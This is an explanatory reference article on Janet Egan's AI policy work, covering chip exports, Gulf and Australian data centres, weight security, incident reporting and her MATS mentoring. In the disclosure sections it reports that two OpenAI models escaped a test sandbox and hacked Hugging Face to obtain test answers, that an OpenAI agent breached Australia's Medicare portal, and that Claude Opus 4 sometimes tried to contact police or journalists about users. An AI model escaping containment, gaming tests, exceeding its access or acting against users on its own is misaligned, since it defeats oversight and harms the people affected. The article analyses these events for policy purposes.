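Egan wants a separate agreement with each country, covering more than chips. For example, the United States might work with India on drug development and with Brazil on farming. To help pay for such projects, she asks Congress to give more money and freedom to the Development Finance Corporation. This US government investor had already used almost $50 billion of its $60 billion limit.

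Allies matter to Egan's argument because she expects the United States to run short of power. She cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that a leading training run will probably need 5 gigawatts as early as 2030. The research organisation RAND puts the figure as high as 8 gigawatts. Data centres in Virginia were waiting four to seven years for a grid connection. However, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that the United States connects new sites to power faster than most countries, although local opposition is growing.

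Egan's model for Australia is Pine Gap, a top-secret base in the desert near Alice Springs. Australia and the United States established it by treaty in 1966 and still staff it jointly. Egan suggests that a similarly remote site, built to US security standards, could house frontier compute, with AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, as the framework.

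Pine Gap is a good precedent for sharing secrets, but not for powering a large data centre. Egan suggests solar energy with batteries, and points to American storage projects totalling more than six gigawatts. That figure measures how fast the batteries can deliver energy, not how much they store. A 5-gigawatt data centre would use 70 gigawatt-hours during 14 hours without sun, while six gigawatts of typical four-hour batteries would store 24 gigawatt-hours. Wind or gas would reduce the need for storage, but Australia would still have to build a very large power system in a remote place.

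### Security conditions

Egan sets three conditions for data centres in the Gulf. Operators must protect model weights and other secrets against hackers and intruders, screen customers so that Chinese developers cannot rent the chips, and prevent anyone from diverting the hardware to China. She proposes the rescinded Framework's security requirements as a starting point.

Model weights are valuable because a thief who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. They are also easier to guard than ideas. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that the files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and it is hard to send them out unnoticed. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying takes about three months:

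8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8 × 10^6 seconds, or about 93 days.

A limit that strict would suit a training site better than one that serves millions of users. For finished models, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special data centers that divide the computers into zones and use data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction.

Few data centres are likely to meet such a standard today. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 study that concluded that neither existing data centres nor AI companies could stop a determined state from stealing weights. Egan is therefore asking the Gulf states for protection that American sites may lack. An article in Lawfare describes a simpler danger. American and Chinese companies often rent space in the same building abroad, where a spy can walk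 in and plant a device. This danger is relevant to Brazil's largest project, which rents space to other companies. Egan thinks it highly likely that some of them are Chinese.

Partner countries worry that the American government will read their data. Egan proposes confidential computing to address this. Computers normally encrypt data in storage and in transit but decrypt it to work on it. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts data only inside a sealed area that the cloud company cannot read. The customer can also request a signed statement from the chip of which software is running there, and release the decryption key only if it lists the expected software. Egan cites a "sovereign cloud" that Microsoft is developing for the Abu Dhabi government with the Emirati firm Core42.

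Customer checks can still work under confidential computing, because the provider can see who is paying and how many chips they use. But the provider can also still switch the service off. That power is central to Egan's case for compute as a source of influence, so no technical measure can fully reassure a partner that fears it.

### Is the Abu Dhabi campus subfrontier?

The UAE deal is the largest test of Egan's strategy. It reportedly lets the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, and perhaps 2030. The Emirati company G42 would get 20 percent of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest. G42 must match every facility it builds in the UAE with an equivalent one in the United States.

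G42's share alone is large. Assume that each chip delivers 9 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a little over twice the speed this reference assumed for an H100. In 90 days, one year's allocation could perform

100,000 × (9 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) = about 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Egan gives an estimate of 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP for training Grok 4, the largest training run known when her report appeared. G42 could have matched that amount of compute with one year's supply of chips.

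The full campus is planned for 5 gigawatts, which is what IFP expects a leading training run to need by 2030. If each chip takes about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the campus could hold 2.5 million chips, or five years of imports at the full rate. It would be a frontier site on IFP's forecast if its owners finished it by 2030 and connected the chips into one system. It would have five-eighths of the power needed on RAND's higher forecast.

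Egan's report says that the United States should control the largest clusters and that the Gulf states should not overtake it, but sets no limit in FLOP, chips or gigawatts. The campus may meet these conditions, because G42's share would be a fifth, or 1 gigawatt, and American companies would run the rest. But those companies would still be operating in the UAE, which is not among the closest allies Egan wants to share frontier training with. Egan also notes that when G42 gave up its Chinese investments to win Microsoft's backing, the investments reportedly went to another fund controlled by G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed.

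A usable rule would need a limit that changes as the frontier advances, such as capping each foreign cluster at a set share of the size of the largest American one. Without such a limit, officials can call almost any sale subfrontier.

### Objections and replies

Egan disputes some critics' claim that strict conditions will push the Gulf states towards China. She argues that China cannot make enough AI chips for itself and, by some estimates, is at least four years behind in hardware. This is convincing for a campus of several gigawatts. But if the UAE has no other supplier, the United States could refuse to build up a potential rival and lose little for now, so Egan's case for supplying the UAE depends on what China will be able to export later.

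Smaller buyers can already turn to Chinese suppliers. In December 2025, Egan and her colleagues Gertz, Remler and Scanlon wrote in CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* that Alibaba and Huawei were marketing "AI in a box", a package of chips, cloud services and models. They also warned that large-scale sales of H200s to China would free Chinese chips for export. The sales that President Trump approved that month could therefore weaken Egan's reply to the critics.

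Tariffs raise a different problem, because a country in a trade dispute with the United States may not want to depend on it for AI. Egan accepts this risk but argues, as she did in January, that distrusting the United States does not by itself give a country its own supply chain. Her report also warns, however, that American restrictions are driving partners to build alternatives, and cites a European plan to raise the equivalent of $230 billion for AI data centres. Her argument is stronger for chips, which few countries can make, than for cloud services, which many countries can run on chips bought from Nvidia.

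The third objection is that compute may matter less in future. Egan concedes that the benefits of scale could level off or that new methods could need far fewer chips, but she sees no sign of this yet. Even steady efficiency gains would cause problems for her strategy, however. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a model as capable as Grok 4 would take only 8 × 10^25 FLOP two years later, which about 26,000 H100s could supply in 90 days. Subfrontier compute sold today could therefore train models equal to today's frontier within a few years, so the security conditions will have to cover smaller sites too.

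### The export programme and the Gulf in 2026

The Trump administration has adopted the promotional half of this approach in the American AI Exports Program, which helps groups of companies sell chips, data centres, models and applications abroad as a package. In their December comments on the program's design, Egan and colleagues recommended that the government concentrate on "swing markets" that private companies might neglect, let companies offer parts of a package, and require security safeguards from all companies.

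The programme opened for applications in April 2026. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, officials consider export controls, end use and cybersecurity when they choose packages, as Egan and her colleagues had hoped. Buyers can also take single layers of a package. But the government named no priority countries. Just Security's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* warns that the programme may reward deals that companies would have made anyway. The first project the government advertised was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American firms already sell.

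By July the government had received 78 applications from companies to take part, three times its estimate, but officials were short of staff, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups and promised them priority in export reviews, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The department had by then renamed the programme American SI Exports, for "Super Intelligence". Applications for specific foreign projects were due to open on 30 November, according to the Chinese news site Sina (2026).

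Foreign governments may be harder to persuade. In CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), Egan's colleagues say the programme's success may depend on demands for AI sovereignty, or national control over AI. France, for example, moved its national health database from Microsoft to a French provider after years of controversy over possible American access to the data. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* advises officials to avoid talk of American "dominance" and to give partners tools to test the models themselves.

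Egan's three conditions do not cover the danger of military attacks on data centres in the Gulf. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, in response to the American campaign against Iran. The attacks cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Brookings notes that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a site's physical safety, and that air defences may fail against repeated attacks by cheap drones. In August it still described the American agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as projects that might not be "realized".

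The attacks strengthen Egan's case for putting the most valuable training in places like central Australia. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) also favour working with democracies. They argue in *The Compute Coalition* that these countries have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

The government's November 2026 rule on remote access restored some of the control it gave up in May 2025. The rule also covers chips sent to Brazil, where Egan wanted safeguards against remote use by China.

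Egan's view of what limits American AI has also changed. Her July 2025 report stressed energy, which the Gulf has in abundance. In the CNAS analysis *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, James Sanders, Egan and Rory Madigan write that chip production became a binding constraint in 2026. Foreign power stations cannot relieve that shortage, and while it lasts, sending chips to G42 leaves fewer for American developers to buy.

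## Government readiness for AI risks, and Egan's MATS mentoring

Shortages of chips and power could hold back American AI. In March 2025 Egan and Cole Salvador argued in Just Security that a disaster could too, by turning the public against the technology. Their article, *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, compares AI with nuclear power, which more than half of Americans wanted to expand in the early 1970s.

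### The comparison with nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By 1984 nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear energy. Egan and Salvador cite a statistical analysis that links the accident to a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. Countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster than before it.

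Egan and Salvador feared that a major AI failure, for example in cybersecurity or biotechnology, would likewise lead to restrictive laws and let China overtake the United States. They wanted the government to keep its AI experts, set up a central system for reporting AI incidents and agree response plans with industry. At the time, the government was reportedly planning to dismiss 500 people from the agency that housed its AI Safety Institute.

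The comparison supports the claim that public reaction can far exceed the harm done, since Three Mile Island killed nobody. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), Egan, Michaels and Withers estimate that powering the whole world with nuclear energy in 2024 would have caused about 5,300 deaths from accidents and pollution, compared with 4.4 million for coal.

But Three Mile Island does not support their remedy well. The plant had a federal regulator and its containment worked as designed, yet public support collapsed. Better preparation might therefore limit the damage from an AI accident without preventing the backlash. The construction figures may also overstate the effect of the accidents, because American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed.

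AI became an election issue in 2026 without a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. AI and data centres were a factor for more than half of voters in the November midterms, according to an NBC exit poll cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Preventing accidents may not be enough to keep public support if people also object to the data centres.

### Knowing what AI models can do

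*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* makes nine recommendations in response to the warning. Its authors call AI risk "a public problem in private hands", because the government is responsible for national security while companies hold most of the technical knowledge. They want the government to develop three capacities: situational awareness (understanding new AI capabilities and risks), policy agility (changing rules quickly) and incident response.

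In 2025 the government could test new models before release only if companies agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The documents that Google and xAI published with Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 did not explicitly mention sharing information with the government.

Egan and colleagues want CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks, while other agencies contribute their knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons. They argue that testing the best American models also gives early warning, because cheaper and openly available models usually gain the same abilities soon after.

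CAISI had little money for this role. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for 2024, though it may have received only about $6 million, and implicitly repeated the allotment for 2025. A government technology fund awarded another $10 million, but agencies usually have to repay such grants. The equivalent British institute was due to receive $88 million for 2026. The report's appendix proposes $59.2 million a year for CAISI:

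| Item | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in cyber, biological and foreign risks | 35 | $12.0 million |
| General evaluation and AI scientists | 20 | $6.8 million |
| Information security | 10 | $3.4 million |
| Leadership, liaison, legal and other staff | 35 | $12.0 million |
| Contracts, grants, events and travel | – | $20.0 million |
| Compute | – | $5.0 million |
| **Total** | **100** | **$59.2 million** |

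The staff costs are based on a salary of $190,000, plus 80 percent for benefits and overheads. That salary is near the top of the federal scale, but OpenAI was offering evaluation staff up to $370,000 plus shares, so CAISI would still struggle to recruit. The allowance for compute also looks small. At the prices used in the first section, $5 million buys about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the old reporting threshold for a training run. That would pay for many tests of finished models but few experiments that involve training large ones.

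The government has not followed either recommendation on CAISI. CAISI's budget was still about $10 million in July 2026, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), by Ruby Scanlon and Egan. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in this review (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI did expand its own testing agreements with companies, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*.

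Egan and colleagues also want Congress to protect employees who warn the government about dangerous AI. Existing law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, but a company can build a dangerous model without breaking any law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. By November 2025 it was still in committee. The issue arose again in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that one of them said the three were fired for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

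### Changing policy in time

A federal rule typically takes two to three years to write. Egan and colleagues note that the Trump administration took 180 days to prepare its AI Action Plan, the national strategy it published in July 2025. During those 180 days, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled. Delay matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can take them back.

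The report therefore proposes a permanent working group on AI and national security, led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. For each type of risk, the group would write a playbook listing the government's legal powers and the officials who need to know. It would also report to Congress every quarter so lawmakers could quickly fill gaps in those powers.

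Some existing powers have limits. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only to threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad, so it would be a poor fit for an accident at an American laboratory. Agencies can also issue interim final rules, like the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, but Egan and colleagues warn that agencies have drawn criticism for overusing them.

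In June 2026 the government showed that it could act quickly. Its intervention took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. As the title suggests, the government needs options between doing nothing and a shutdown. A good playbook would set out options such as limiting a model to approved users or blocking particular functions before an emergency occurs.

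The closest equivalent to the proposed working group is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It brings several agencies together, as Egan and colleagues wanted, but officials will need more than an assessment to know what to do in an emergency.

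### Responding to incidents

An AI incident could affect power grids, banks and military systems at once, so several agencies would have to respond together. Egan and colleagues want the government to start by defining an AI incident. Their definition would include attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that endanger critical infrastructure or national security.

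They also want AI companies to help update the response plans of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and to join a planned centre for sharing information about threats. Exercises would let officials and companies practise together. CISA held two such exercises in 2024 and used the lessons in guidance it published in January 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes similar exercises run by RAND, in which participants diagnose a national crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor.

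An AI Security Review Board would investigate incidents and publish what it could. Its model is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which blamed Microsoft's "inadequate" security culture in its report on a 2023 Chinese hack of US government email. That board completed only three major investigations. Its members worked part-time and could not compel companies to give evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. The new board would have full-time members and subpoena power, and companies that cooperated would get legal protections.

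The government has taken partial steps towards these proposals. Executive Order 14409 calls for a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities but provides no new money for it. Lau and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents. The commission can compel evidence, but because it is investigating possible violations of consumer law, companies are likely to focus on defending themselves. The proposed board would instead encourage them to share what went wrong.

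### Should disclosure be compulsory?

In 2025 Egan and colleagues wanted the Office of Science and Technology Policy to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation failed, but they did not ask for immediate mandates. One possible legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. President Biden used it for his AI reporting rules, and critics called this a misuse of a defence law to regulate peacetime industry. The act's main powers expired in September 2025.

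One serious argument against early mandates is that officials who write rules before they have good evidence may regulate the wrong thing. Egan and colleagues recall the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders sought a pause in training models larger than GPT-4, and argue that a halt would have deprived the United States of major advances. Mandates can also damage cooperation, because a company that fears penalties may share only what the law requires. Cooperation has let CAISI and its British counterpart help OpenAI and Anthropic find weaknesses in their safeguards. The Windows on Theory blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) accepts some restrictions but calls for them to address specific, measurable risks.

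Egan and colleagues also note that European organisations contributed to just under a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 percent in 2024. This is weak evidence against the EU's AI Act, because the Act didn't come into force until August 2024.

The main problem with voluntary disclosure is that it can put honest developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic drew criticism when it reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the police or journalists about users' misconduct, although later tests found the same tendency in competitors' models. Lawyers reportedly advised one developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because doing so might expose the company to lawsuits or regulation. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to "think carefully before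 making voluntary commitments". Egan and colleagues expected this kind of pressure to weaken voluntary disclosure.

By then Egan had moved towards supporting mandates. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. In their article that month, Scanlon and Egan called for mandatory incident reporting, even for models that companies use only internally. They cited evidence that OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion for about a week. Their proposal avoids some objections to early regulation, because companies would report events that had already happened and could still release models without permission.

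Egan did not co-write *The AGI Moment*, a CNAS report published in September 2026. CNAS lists Paul Scharre as its only author.

The US government still relied on voluntary measures. In September, AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

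### Two tests of voluntary disclosure

Two other events in 2026 test these arguments, though the comparison is this reference's, not Egan's. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

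A delay this long is a reason to make reporting compulsory, but a duty to report helps only once a company has detected the breach. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill that Scanlon and Egan discuss, would cover "significant" incidents, so a company could argue that a breach with minor effects does not qualify. A report to the US government would help Australia only if American officials passed it on. Egan and colleagues had recommended agreements with other countries on how to respond to incidents, and these could set a deadline for warning the country affected.

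Voluntary disclosure worked better in the second case, in which Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that the companies had restricted access to the findings. But companies have less reason to hide a discovery that shows how capable their models are than a breach that exposes their own failure, so this case is weak evidence that they will report accidents promptly.

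The second case also shows why contingency plans matter. *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. The kind of playbook Egan and colleagues propose would establish in advance whether officials could order a pause or only ask for one.

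### Mentoring at MATS

Egan is one of the mentors MATS pairs with its fellows. Her MATS profile describes her approach as "translating technical research into insights that are salient with policymakers".

The profile does not list project topics, past projects or past fellows, and it does not describe what Egan looks for in applicants or how the mentoring runs. Egan's publications give applicants the best indication of the work. *Governing Through the Cloud*, for example, starts with what cloud companies can measure, then considers what regulators could ask of them.
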